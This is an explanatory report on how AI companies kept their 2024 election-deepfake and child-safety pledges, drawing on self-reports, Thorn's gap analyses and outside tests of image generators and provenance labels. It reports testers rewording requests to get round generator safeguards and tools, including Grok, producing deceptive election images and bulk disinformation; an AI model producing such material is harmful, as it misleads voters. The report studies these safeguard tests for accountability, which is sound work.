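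Some omissions also have an innocent explanation, because Warner's nine questions did not match the eight commitments. He asked about provenance signals, public education, help for journalists, contact with candidates, detection, reporting channels and information sharing, but not about assessing models for risk, which was one of the commitments. That commitment applied to 17 of the companies that replied, and ten of them, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, received a "not met" on it. They could have volunteered the information, as Google and Anthropic did, but a company that answered only the questions asked would have received a "not met".

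The reviewers also applied the "not applicable" rule unevenly. GitHub, which hosts software code, pointed out in its update that it was neither a general social network nor a generator of AI media. The reviewers still scored it "not met" on seven commitments, but they excused Truepic, which makes tools for authenticating photos, from two.

There is still a good argument for counting silence against a company, because the signatories had promised the public transparency and each had at least two occasions on which a few paragraphs would have been enough. A company that took credit for signing and then ignored every request deserves some suspicion. But its silence shows only that it failed to report, not that it did no testing or removed no fakes. A fairer score would give separate marks for no report, no mention in a report, a vague claim, a specific claim, and a claim verified by an outsider,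 though nothing in the Brennan Center's review could have earned the last mark.

### What the companies listed as done

The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) contains the companies' own accounts. Many concern Content Credentials, an open standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and edits.

- OpenAI had added this data to all images from DALL·E 3, and had shared a tool for detecting those images with research and journalism groups.
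- TikTok had begun to read Content Credentials and label the posts that carried them. LinkedIn was doing the same.
- Google had extended SynthID, its watermark, to text and video as well as images and audio.
- Meta had begun in May to label images made with other companies' generators, where it detected shared industry signals.
- ElevenLabs was blocking clones of major candidates' voices, and Anthropic had tested its models before elections in India, Mexico, the UK and elsewhere.
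- Microsoft had run more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people involved in politics.
- Truepic had helped the election website Ballotpedia verify the identities of more than 8,000 US candidates.

These claims are specific enough that outsiders could test several of them, and some later tested image generators and labels. But not all of the work resulted from the accord. Meta, for example, had required advertisers to disclose AI-made political content since January 2024, a month before it signed. Other entries had little to do with elections. LG's update was largely about an office assistant for its own employees, which it considered relevant because the assistant cites sources. Nota, which sells AI tools to newsrooms, reported signing up dozens of television stations and newspapers as customers.

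None of the 14 updates included a number for election deepfakes found or removed, although TikTok referred readers to a page with data on removals. Microsoft came closest to measuring its work, reporting that its awareness campaigns had reached more than 350 million people outside the United States. That figure measures audience size and does not show whether fewer of those people believed a fake.

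One of the tools was a free deepfake detector that TrueMedia, itself a signatory, offered to journalists and fact-checkers. Microsoft had cited its partnership with TrueMedia as part of its own progress. On 7 January 2025 TrueMedia announced that it would shut the detector down and release the technology as open source, and it ceased operations a week later. This broke no promise, because the accord's commitments had ended with 2024. The reviewers excused TrueMedia from the December email as "not applicable". But the composite scores don't show that a tool behind two companies' ratings had already shut down.

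### What the reviewers wanted instead

The Brennan Center blamed much of this on the accord's lack of agreed metrics and outside checks. It recommended that any future accord specify what companies must report and what evidence they must provide. It also recommended that signatories pay into a common pool for independent audits, supervised by a board of experts from universities and civil society.

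The common pool is the best of these ideas because it would stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. Companies would still have to agree to it, and a pledge that required audits would probably attract fewer than 27 signatures. The metrics would also need to be chosen carefully. For instance, the number of fakes removed rises both when a platform searches harder and when there are more fakes to find, so it means little without an estimate of how many the platform missed.

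### After 2024

The signatories appear to have let the accord lapse. In June 2026, a year and a half after its term ended, 24 voting-rights and civil-rights organisations asked technology companies to "commit, or re-commit" to its measures for future elections. Their letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), refers only to the 2024 text, which suggests that nobody had replaced it. The organisations called the commitments an important starting place but said implementation had varied and several platforms had since rolled back their election programmes. They also asked for reports before and after the November midterms, with enforcement figures broken down by the rule violated, the language of the post and how the company found it, which would be close to the agreed metrics the accord lacked.

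Individual company plans partly cover chatbot answers, which the accord left out. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes three of these plans. Google's concentrates on AI as a source of voting information, with links to official resources, and Anthropic's includes a banner warning users that its chatbot's answers may be out of date. But each company writes its own plan and can change it alone.

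Sen. Mark Warner also wrote to companies on 16 March 2026, urging them to adopt new measures against manipulated media centred on "transparency, collaboration, and means of enforcement", according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He presented the letters as a follow-up to his requests after Munich. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed 17 recipients. Eight of them had never signed the accord, including xAI, Midjourney, Reddit and Bluesky.

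The Democratic lawmakers who complained of "backsliding" wrote to the companies in October 2026, two weeks before the midterms. DiMolfetta reported that they held senior posts overseeing intelligence and elections, and wanted platforms and AI companies to do more to stop deceptive AI-made media, foreign influence operations and false information about voting. Their party was in the minority, so they could only ask. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the Democrats, having won the midterms, take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could then demand internal records of what a platform detected and removed, which the accord did not require signatories to provide.

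## Reading progress reports: the child-safety principles

The child-safety principles left a fuller record than the election accord, because their signatories had promised regular reports and Thorn collected them. For some companies, Thorn also printed a list of promised work they had not done, headed "Not Yet Implemented". These lists are the most useful part of the record, but only one of the eight large signatories has one.

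### How Thorn collected the reports

Thorn's first three reports, in July 2024, October 2024 and January 2025, covered only the small companies that had agreed to report every three months. The first annual report on all eleven signatories came out on 21 October 2025 and covered the year to April 2025, so its newest information was already about six months old.

Each company could either answer a survey about the steps it had taken and the results it had measured, sometimes with a follow-up interview, or give Thorn a link to a transparency report it had already published. Portnoff and Simpson explained that companies differed in how much time they could spare, what they had to keep confidential and what they already published. A company that answered the survey could then let Thorn compare its answers with its promises on all, some or none of the nine sub-principles.

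Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn had "not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" the information. So where they wrote that they saw no gap, they meant that the company's account, if true, would meet the commitment.

| Company | How it reported | Gap analysis in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Link only | None |
| Anthropic | Survey and link | None |
| Google | Survey and link | None |
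| Meta | Survey | None |
| Microsoft | Link only | None |
| Mistral AI | Survey | Yes, on seven of the nine sub-principles |
| OpenAI | Survey | None |
| Stability AI | Link only | None |

The three small companies also let Thorn publish their gaps, so four of the eleven signatories have lists of missing work. A reader who skims the annual report could conclude that Mistral AI had done worse than OpenAI or Meta, but its gaps appear only because it let Thorn publish them. The other seven large signatories are best recorded as "not assessed".

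Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI are the hardest to judge, because the annual report only links to their documents. The companies wrote these for other purposes (Amazon's is its general transparency report on CSAM for 2024), so readers have to work out for themselves which parts relate to each promise. Stability AI's link does lead to a transparency report, which it had promised to publish annually from 2025.

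### What the other five reported

| Company | Cleaning training data | Stress-testing | Provenance | Hosting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Still setting up matching against lists of CSAM hashes; had begun to filter adult content from web images | Tested 100% of its models | Not applicable: no image, video or audio output | Hosts no outside models; assessed 100% of its new ones before release |
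| Google | Filters at several stages; found "a number of instances" of CSAM in 2025 and reported them | More than 19,000 test prompts; more than 700,000 responses evaluated in 2024 | Requires a robust signal, such as its SynthID watermark, in apps that make images, audio or video | Usage policies and staged releases; no figures |
| Meta | Filters data used in research, with two exceptions; no figures | Tests as far as the law allows; no figures | Metadata and watermarks on its image generator Imagine | Tests its own models and bans child exploitation in its terms; no figures |
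| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity; 100% of datasets | Automated tests; no results | Relies on its supplier, Black Forest Labs, which uses Content Credentials | Hosts no outside models; assessed 100% of its new ones |
| OpenAI | "Takes steps" to remove CSAM; no figures | Several kinds of test on all types of model; no figures | Content Credentials on everything it generates, plus an internal detection tool | Hosts no outside models |

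A year after promising to detect and remove CSAM from its training data, Anthropic wrote that it was "in the process of" adopting measures to keep such material out. Anthropic thereby admitted a gap, though Thorn did not list it as one. Its answer looks worse than OpenAI's but is the better report, because OpenAI answered the same question in a single sentence with nothing a reader could criticise or check.

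Google was the only one of the five to say that it had found CSAM in its training data. It said it had reported the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives such reports. This admission is better evidence of a working filter than a claim to have found nothing. Google did not say how many instances it found or which models would have been trained on them.

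Meta does not filter a dataset if people have reviewed all of it, or if the source platform already screens for abuse material to industry standards. To decide whether a platform does so, Meta considers, among other things, whether its terms prohibit CSAM and whether it says publicly that it monitors for it, so part of Meta's self-report depends on what other companies say about themselves.

### Figures that answer a different question

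Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100 per cent of its datasets for CSAM and child sexual exploitation material. In a footnote, Portnoff and Simpson explain that the figure refers to datasets run through Mistral AI's filter for adult content. That filter was not designed to find abuse material, and Mistral AI declined to disclose how accurate it was. Adult-content filters can miss CSAM because it often has low production values or hides where the abuser made it. They can also miss exploitation material, which can include images of clothed children. The general filter that Anthropic had begun to use has the same weakness.

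An adult-content filter is better suited to another promise in the same sub-principle, to address the risk of training a generator on images of children alongside adult sexual content. Removing the adult content reduces that risk. But Mistral AI and Anthropic made no image generators during the year. Google, Meta and OpenAI did, and none described how it dealt with this risk.

In response to the promise to remove nudify services from search results, Google reported that it had removed more than a million web addresses from its search index in 2024 because they contained CSAM. It also described changes that make fake sexual images of real people easier to remove and harder to find. These measures address the images, and Google did not mention the services that make them, although Puglielli and Craanen's searches on Google had turned up such a tool. OpenAI addressed the promise more directly,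 reporting that it had investigated nudify sites and blocked them from ChatGPT's search function.

The testing figures measure how much testing the companies did. Google evaluated more than 700,000 responses but did not report how many were unacceptable, or whether the share fell after its developers made changes. Anthropic's figure of 100 per cent means that it tested every model, as it had promised, but does not show how the models performed. Failure rates before and after each fix would be far more informative, and Thorn's handbook recommends the kind of repeated testing that would produce them.

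Counts of detected uploads are also easy to misread. Anthropic found 859 instances of CSAM among files that users uploaded and sent 859 reports to NCMEC, so it apparently reported everything it found. Google reported more than 600 in 2024. Mistral AI reported zero, but it had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service and was still auditing its text prompts. The zero may mean that nobody uploaded such material or that Mistral's own classifiers missed it.

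### One company's gaps as questions for the rest

Thorn listed nine things Mistral AI had not done. The company did not screen the output of its cloud service for abuse material, and it had not found out what safeguards Black Forest Labs used. It had not assessed older models either. Its figure of 100 per cent for assessments covers only newly hosted models, which is easy to miss without Thorn's list. Its model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users, had no section on child safety.

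Thorn also wrote that Mistral AI had no measures against people using its AI agents to exploit children, or using its coding tools to build nudify services. Other signatories offered similar products. Anthropic, for instance, reported that it had built defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) before it launched a feature for operating a computer. It described no measures against the use of agents for child exploitation. In a summary published alongside the annual report, Thorn wrote that it was "not yet seeing meaningful mitigations" for agents and coding tools, without naming companies. The gap seems to have been common, but Thorn named only Mistral AI for it.

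Provenance is similar. Thorn told four companies, including Mistral AI, that they had not yet made sure their provenance signals would survive deliberate misuse, because anyone can strip metadata from a file. OpenAI also attached metadata, though it had its own detection tool too, and wrote that it was still improving its methods for such cases. Meta conceded that its watermarks "may not fully address" attempts to remove them. A reader can reasonably ask OpenAI and Meta the questions Thorn asked Mistral AI, but can't assume that Thorn would have reached the same finding about them.

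### Thorn's lessons from the first year

The summary opens with "progress worth celebrating", including hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content. Civitai accounts for almost all of the attempts in the annual report, with 338,292 prompts. Invoke reported 3,302, and none of the large signatories gave a comparable number, so readers can learn little from the total about the companies with the most users.

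The lessons that follow are more useful:

- **Training data:** companies need tools and expert reviewers specific to CSAM, because adult-content filters miss too much. Removing CSAM is also not enough on its own, since a model can still combine innocent images of children with adult material.
- **Provenance:** adoption in open-source releases is "nearly zero".
- **Open-weight models:** developers should clean the data, test for misuse and take user reports just as they do for models on their own servers, and should pay for research into safeguards that survive modification by users.
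- **Hosting and search:** sites that host models do not consistently check them before making them available, and search engines do not consistently remove abusive tools from their results.
- **Outside evaluation:** independent testers find problems that a company's own staff overlook.
- **Reports to hotlines:** companies should state whether an image is AI-generated, altered or real when they know, so that police can look first for children in danger.

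Thorn has an interest in the lesson about training data, because it supplies the kind of detection tools it recommends. OpenAI uses its CSAM classifier and its Safer software, and Invoke uses its list of abusive models. Thorn also gave feedback on OpenAI's proposals for US child-protection policy, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). Nothing in the annual report suggests that Thorn was lenient with its customers, and the report lists specific gaps for Invoke. The footnote about Mistral AI's filter is also reasonable regardless of who sells the alternative. But Thorn recruits the signatories, advises them and supplies some of them with software, so it is badly placed to audit them as well.

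### Why the law makes testing difficult

In an ordinary stress test, a tester tries to get a forbidden output from a model and keeps any successes as evidence. The developer then changes the model, and the tester tries again. With CSAM, a tester who succeeded would create an illegal image, and keeping it would mean possessing it. Meta reported that US federal law prohibits even an attempt to create CSAM, including for safety testing, so a test could be a crime even if the model produced no such image.

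Meta nevertheless called its testing "highly effective". It tests for "CSAM-adjacent" violations, which presumably means material close to the legal line. These tests are worth doing, but they can't directly measure how often a model would cross that line. The British government acknowledged this problem in its own law. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing this directly or faced significant legal risk. He added that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

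The government responded with a legal defence for authorised testers. Tech firms and child-safety charities could examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. A bill already before Parliament allowed ministers to authorise tests for CSAM. Hanson explained that the amendments extended this power to other abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and NCII. The defence would protect only people the minister had authorised, and only against offences specified in regulations.

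The bill is now law. It also created an offence of possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to make CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. A researcher who obtained such a model to study it would therefore need the defence too. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the defence as a power for the minister to permit "relevant organisations" to hold these models for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what they can do.

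The Act allows testing only if ministers make regulations permitting it, and they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The defence also would not help a company testing in the United States, where the federal law that Meta described still applies. Thorn wants "structured public-private partnerships" to make testing lawful and safe, which would probably need similar legislation in other countries.

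The law explains why no company published a rate at which its model produced CSAM, but not why Mistral AI withheld the accuracy of its classifiers or why most large signatories did without a gap analysis. Companies can also lawfully test for some related harms, and Google reported that its prompts covered grooming in text as well as sexualised images.

### Detection rates for one classifier

A company can lawfully test how well a detector works by cooperating with an organisation allowed to hold abuse material. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM, even if no hash list contains it yet. NCMEC had given the company controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

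The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged "Black" in the test set, and between 84.5 and 90.3 per cent of those for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier would miss nearly four in ten abuse images of Black children, compared with no more than about one in six for any other group. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other data, such as the British police database, probably perform differently.

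They praise OpenAI for disclosing the difference and want it to investigate the cause and show improvement. They think fear of criticism or legal liability is one of the main reasons other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards. Without the cards, nobody can tell whether those developers' classifiers are better.

This is still a self-report, since OpenAI ran the tests and chose what to publish. But it is much more useful than anything the company told Thorn about cleaning data or testing models for the annual report. Sites that use the classifier can adjust their thresholds or send more images to human reviewers, and later versions can be compared with a published figure. A progress report could include the same two numbers for every signatory: the share of abuse images its tools catch, and the share of flagged images that are abuse.

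### Thorn's plan for accountability

Thorn (2025) plans to hold the signatories to their promises in three ways. It publishes progress reports to inform the public and apply "pressure where necessary", works with standards bodies so that outsiders can eventually audit companies, and advises legislators on what is technically possible.

The progress reports put uneven pressure on companies. Those that volunteer for a gap analysis get a public list of failings, while the others get a page or two of their own claims. Thorn also weakened the reporting by moving everyone from quarterly to annual reports, which it says will cover "all companies who choose to participate", although every signatory had agreed to report. The quarterly reports had been good at exposing delay. In October 2024, for example, Civitai and Metaphysic both admitted to no further progress since July. By December 2025, when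 Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol written with the UK government's AI Security Institute, it no longer mentioned pressure and said its reports would instead "elevate companies' commitments and encourage shared responsibility".

Work on standards addresses the main weakness, that nobody checks the claims. The protocol covers training, release, hosting and moderation. Thorn, which also leads work on a technical standard at the engineering body IEEE, expects such standards to make audits possible. But companies could decline to adopt a standard, or adopt it and decline an audit, just as most of them declined a gap analysis.

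The advice to legislators may have achieved the most. Thorn says it helped secure a requirement in the EU's code of practice that AI developers document how they remove CSAM from training data. The EU's AI Act clearly influenced Mistral AI, which reported that it was waiting for the Act's final details before settling its approach to provenance, stress-testing and child-safety sections in model cards. It is reasonable to want to do the work once, in the form the law requires, but Mistral AI made its promises in April 2024 without saying that they depended on the Act.

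### The missing second report

If the second annual report had followed the same timetable as the first, it would have covered April 2025 to April 2026 and come out in October 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December. Thorn's progress-report page listed only the first report in August 2026.

The principles have no end date, so the signatories still owe the public regular reports. Some may have published their own, as Anthropic and Google both maintain transparency pages. But without a second joint report, readers have no single place to check whether Anthropic finished setting up its hash matching or whether Mistral AI closed any of its nine gaps.

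## Testing image generators and AI labels from outside

Outsiders can test an image generator without the company's help by sending it a fixed set of requests for deceptive images, recording what it produces, and repeating the test later to see whether the results have changed. They can test AI labels by uploading an AI-generated image that carries a provenance signal and checking whether the platform tells viewers that AI made it. Neither test relies on companies' descriptions of their own work, which are most of what the election accord and the child-safety principles produced.

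The law limits testing for CSAM, so the evidence from refusal tests mostly concerns elections and public figures. Even there, a bad result does not prove that a company broke the accord, because none of its eight commitments explicitly required a generator to refuse anything, and they ran only through 2024. A refusal test measures how well a company's safeguards work, which is what the accord's goal of "reasonable precautions" was about.

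### Choices that change the result

The tester first has to decide what counts as one product. Many chatbots have a fast mode and a slower, more deliberate one, and their safeguards can differ. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in the first round of the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, the slower version of ChatGPT would not make a convincing fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security, while the faster version was more willing. A tester who tried only the slower version would have recorded a refusal.

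Generators also respond differently when someone makes the same request twice. *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, explains that auditors need a very large sample because the output is largely random. But many generators offer no interface for automated tests, so auditors have to work by hand, which is slow and costs money. AlgorithmWatch adds that audits often cover a single service and only English.

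The number of tries also affects whether test results can be compared. Suppose a tool refuses a certain request four times out of five. A tester who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting the image. A tester who asks five times has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, of getting it at least once. Both figures are useful, the first for estimating the risk from a casual user and the second for a persistent one, but comparing them would make a stable tool look as if it had become much worse.

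Failure rates also depend on how testers define failure. In its 2024 tests, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors online hate speech, counted an image as misleading only if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, according to WHDH, a Boston television station. The rule is sensible because a picture of a ballot box with melted lettering fools few people. But under this rule, a generator's failure rate can rise because its images become more realistic, even if it refuses requests just as often as before.

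A tool may also do something between complying and refusing, such as drawing a cartoon, adding a warning mark or leaving out the incriminating detail. If testers can record only compliance or refusal, they will classify these results inconsistently. It is better to count them separately and let readers decide which are acceptable.

Brewster and Rubinson (2024), in *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, found Grok "at least 35 percent more likely" than DALL-E and Midjourney to produce false or misleading news images. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the report. If a rival failed 40 per cent of the time, the finding could mean either that Grok failed at least 54 per cent of the time (35 per cent more) or at least 75 per cent (35 percentage points more). Publishing the counts removes the ambiguity.

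### The 2024 tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) published *Fake Image Factories* in March 2024, the month after companies signed the accord. Its researchers gave four tools (Midjourney, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio) 40 requests each about the US presidential election. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of the 160 runs. The researchers reworded some requests to get past restrictions, so the figure partly measures how well the tools resist deliberate misuse.

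Midjourney did worst, failing in 65 per cent of its runs (26 of 40), according to the business news site Verdict. The four tools failed about 66 times in total, so the other three failed in about 40 of 120 runs, or one in three. OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI had all signed the accord, and Midjourney had not. The signatories did better on average, but with only one non-signatory in the sample, the difference could easily come from the products rather than the pledge. The signatories had also had very little time to act on it. Global News' *AI tools are generating misleading election images, researchers say* pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft already had policies against misleading content, so their failures were at least failures to enforce their own rules.

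ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every request about a candidate, so all their failures involved other subjects, such as voting and election fraud, which are harder to filter than candidates' names.

Midjourney later promised to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the election. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), Midjourney still produced misleading images of the two men in half of the tests. The company was outside the accord, but this is the clearest evidence of a broken promise in the 2024 tests because Midjourney had specified what it would block and when.

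A year later, the Tow Center at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. It found that the rules still varied widely, and Columbia Journalism Review called them a "patchwork of restrictions".

### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center, which had scored the accord's signatories on their own reports, ran its own tests between February and August 2026, before the US midterms. The researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and pressed six chatbots to endorse claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the Center's Lawrence Norden, reports that all six refused every time, although half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or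 a bad citation. The chatbots did best in text, which the accord did not cover.

They did much worse with images. All six image generators in the spring test produced fake election material, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. In *The Second AI Election*, published on the law and policy site Just Security on 18 September, Norden and Harris (2026) wrote that tests of six popular models showed how easily users could bypass election safeguards. They also recommended steps for companies, lawmakers and civil society to take before November.

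The Center reran the spring requests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported on 22 October in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real improvements. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two others had made convincing fakes easier to produce and the rest had changed little.

| Tool | Accord signatory? | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
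|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Occasionally made realistic fakes; fast and slow versions behaved differently | Consistently drew cartoons; the slow version refused the fake memo outright |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Made fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes with no visible watermark; an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Yes | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
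| Runway | No | Drew a ballot-tampering scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail | Not among the tools that changed markedly |

Most of the chatbots also refused to help the researchers produce deceptive material in bulk. Grok complied, and its response at first included a statement that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. When the researchers tried again more recently, the statement was gone, but Grok still complied. Its developer, xAI, had never signed the accord.

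The results for Google and Meta are disappointing because both had signed the accord, yet their image generators became easier to misuse before the first national US election after it expired. Neither company broke a promise under the accord, though, and some of the test images would have fallen outside its definition of a deceptive fake anyway. For example, a picture of an anonymous person at a drop box does not show a candidate or election official, or give false information about how to vote. The fake executive order is closer to the definition, because a reader could conclude from it that mail voting was no longer allowed.

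Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seemed to be gone and that he had seen no recent reporting on it. He thought the changed political climate had let many companies "off the hook". The Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published its study, and Norden said those that had answered were willing to talk.

### OpenAI's cartoons and NewsGuard's 80 per cent

OpenAI announced the change on 20 October in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). When users ask for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, the generator now returns stylised illustrations instead of realistic pictures. OpenAI wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence. The new behaviour matches what the Brennan Center saw, and the outside test and OpenAI's published explanation are stronger evidence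 together than either is alone.

In a NewsGuard test about a week later, however, OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases, according to *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026).

Both findings can be right, because the requests were about different things. The Brennan Center's examples are about ballots, memos and voting rules, which OpenAI's new measure covers. NewsGuard's were about candidates, and a smear against a candidate need not depict election interference or discourage anyone from voting. In 2024, ChatGPT Plus had the opposite weakness. It blocked requests for images of the candidates but failed on other election subjects. In January 2024, as AlgorithmWatch recalled, OpenAI said that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates.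 The 2026 statement has no such general rule. It bans deception and election interference, which OpenAI then has to detect.

The accord focused on candidates, so NewsGuard's result is better evidence than the Brennan Center's of whether OpenAI still does what it pledged in 2024. A company could improve on the subject of one well-publicised test but remain weak on the subject of the next. Testers can guard against this by keeping some requests private and changing them between rounds, but they then need enough requests to compare the rounds fairly.

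### How large a change is more than chance

Suppose a tester sends the same tool 20 requests in spring and 20 in October, trying each one once. The tool refuses 10 in spring and 16 in October. That rise from 50 to 80 per cent could be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to find out. The tool refused 26 of the 40 requests overall. If its behaviour had not changed, those 26 refusals would be spread randomly over the two rounds. The probability that exactly *a* of them fall in spring is

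C(20, *a*) × C(20, 26 − *a*) / C(40, 26),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up the probabilities for 10 or fewer gives 4.8 per cent. The tester would have been just as struck by a fall of the same size, so the figure doubles to 9.6 per cent. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent before they call a change more than chance, so 16 refusals are not enough. With 17, the figure is 4.1 per cent.

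| Refusals in spring (of 20) | Refusals needed in October (of 20) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 15 | 20 |

With 20 requests per round, a tool that starts at 50 per cent has to rise to 85 per cent before the change can be distinguished from chance. With 100 requests per round, a rise to about 65 per cent is enough. Small samples also make single results imprecise. A failure rate of 80 per cent based on 10 requests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, while 100 requests would narrow the range to about 71 to 87 per cent.

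Testers who repeat the same requests can learn more from a small sample by looking only at the requests whose outcome changed. If the tool itself has not changed, each of these outcomes is equally likely to have moved in either direction. Five changes would all go the same way, in either direction, 6.3 per cent of the time by chance, and six would do so 3.1 per cent of the time. Six requests that went from refused to fulfilled, with none going the other way, would therefore be good evidence that the tool's safeguards had weakened.

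Meta AI's executive order is one such change. It shows that the tool can make an image it had earlier refused, but a single change could come from either a weaker safeguard or chance. Gemini's missing watermark is better evidence if it was missing from every image, since a generator is unlikely to drop it at random. ChatGPT's switch to cartoons is the most convincing evidence because it was consistent and OpenAI announced the cause.

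Testers would need stronger evidence of a change for two reasons. If they compare six tools at the 5 per cent level, they have up to a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of finding at least one change where there was none. And 20 versions of the same ballot-fraud scene are not 20 independent requests, because one filter may catch or miss all of them together.

### Refusing too much

A tool that refused every political request would get a perfect score in all of these tests, but a cartoonist couldn't use it for political work. The accord also called for care with satire, so a company could fall short by refusing too many requests as well as too few. OpenAI defends the cartoons its tool makes on these grounds, saying that the approach "preserves room for illustrations and social commentary". Its rules against election interference also apply to cartoons.

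A company can't tell where an image from its generator will end up. A realistic picture of a senator at a protest she never attended may be obvious satire in a magazine and a smear in an anonymous post. Refusing to generate the picture prevents both uses, while generating it with a provenance signal allows both and leaves it to the platform to warn viewers.

Ahmed favours more caution, and wants companies to treat elections as a sensitive category and apply the same safeguards in fast and slow modes. He also thinks refusing may sometimes be better than producing a watered-down image such as Runway's, because another tool could restore the missing detail. Refusal seems right for fake government documents, since a clearly marked specimen would serve nearly all honest uses. It is less convincing for pictures of politicians, because ridiculing them has a long history and they are often in power.

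Testers can measure this trade-off by including legitimate requests, such as an editorial cartoon of a candidate or a plain picture of a polling station, and publishing both the share of deceptive requests the tool refused and the share of legitimate requests it fulfilled. Readers could then easily see if a company had raised the first rate by sharply lowering the second.

### Where an AI label gets lost

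Because generators make realistic fakes, it matters a lot whether viewers learn that an image came from AI. Several platforms said in their 2024 updates that they read provenance signals, and Meta said so again in its February 2026 election plan, according to EconoTimes.

A signal has to get through several steps before it helps anyone, and different companies control them.

| Step | What can go wrong | How an outsider can check |
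|---|---|---|
| The generator attaches a signal | It attaches none, or the company drops one | Inspect a newly made file |
| The file travels | Copying or re-saving removes the metadata | Inspect the file again after ordinary sharing |
| A platform or chatbot looks for the signal | It doesn't look, or recognises only some companies' signals | Upload a file known to carry one |
| The platform shows a label | The label is missing or hard to find | View the post from another account |
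| The viewer takes notice | People overlook the label or disbelieve it | Run an experiment |

If each of the first four steps worked three times out of four, only about 32 per cent of AI images (0.75⁴) would reach viewers with a label. Every company in the chain could still truthfully report that its own part usually worked.

OpenAI marks its images with two signals because they fail in different ways. Content Credentials can hold a lot of information but are easy to remove. Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI began adding in 2026, holds less, but OpenAI says it can survive screenshots.

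Even when a signal survives, another company's tool may not be able to read it. Norden complained that OpenAI's tool would not necessarily be able to read the marks Gemini puts on its images. The problem can remain even when both companies use the same kind of watermark. OpenAI's public checker looks for SynthID watermarks that come from OpenAI, so it may find no match for a Gemini image that has its own SynthID watermark. The lack of a match therefore does not show that an image is real.

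OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it would be happy to work with social networks "as they consider steps to protect elections" using provenance signals, which suggests that such use was far from settled. According to EconoTimes, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed six large platforms before the midterms and found that they disclosed little about how their AI features worked or how they tested them. Researchers had little or no access to those systems.

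An upload test does not require this access. The auditor makes harmless images with several generators, confirms that each file carries a signal, and posts them from an ordinary account without declaring them as AI. A second person then checks the posts on a phone and on the web, noting whether there is a label, what it says and how many taps it takes to find. Downloading the image again shows whether the platform removed the signal. The auditor should also post some genuine photographs, because otherwise a platform that labelled everything would pass the test.

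The auditor has to report unlabelled posts by cause. If the generator never attached a signal, the platform had nothing to read, and the developer is at fault. If the uploaded file contained a kind of signal that the platform had said it reads, the platform's claim was wrong, at least for that post.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

People also ask chatbots whether suspicious images are authentic. The Brennan Center's researchers tested this by giving their fakes back to the chatbots. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves, and some invented stories about the events shown or credited the pictures to real photographers.

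Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found similar mistakes with images that were already circulating. Most of the models it tested wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Full Fact counted 39 major errors, on false claims of all kinds, in the first five months of its trial. Some models gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, so their improvement depended on a person having checked the claim first.

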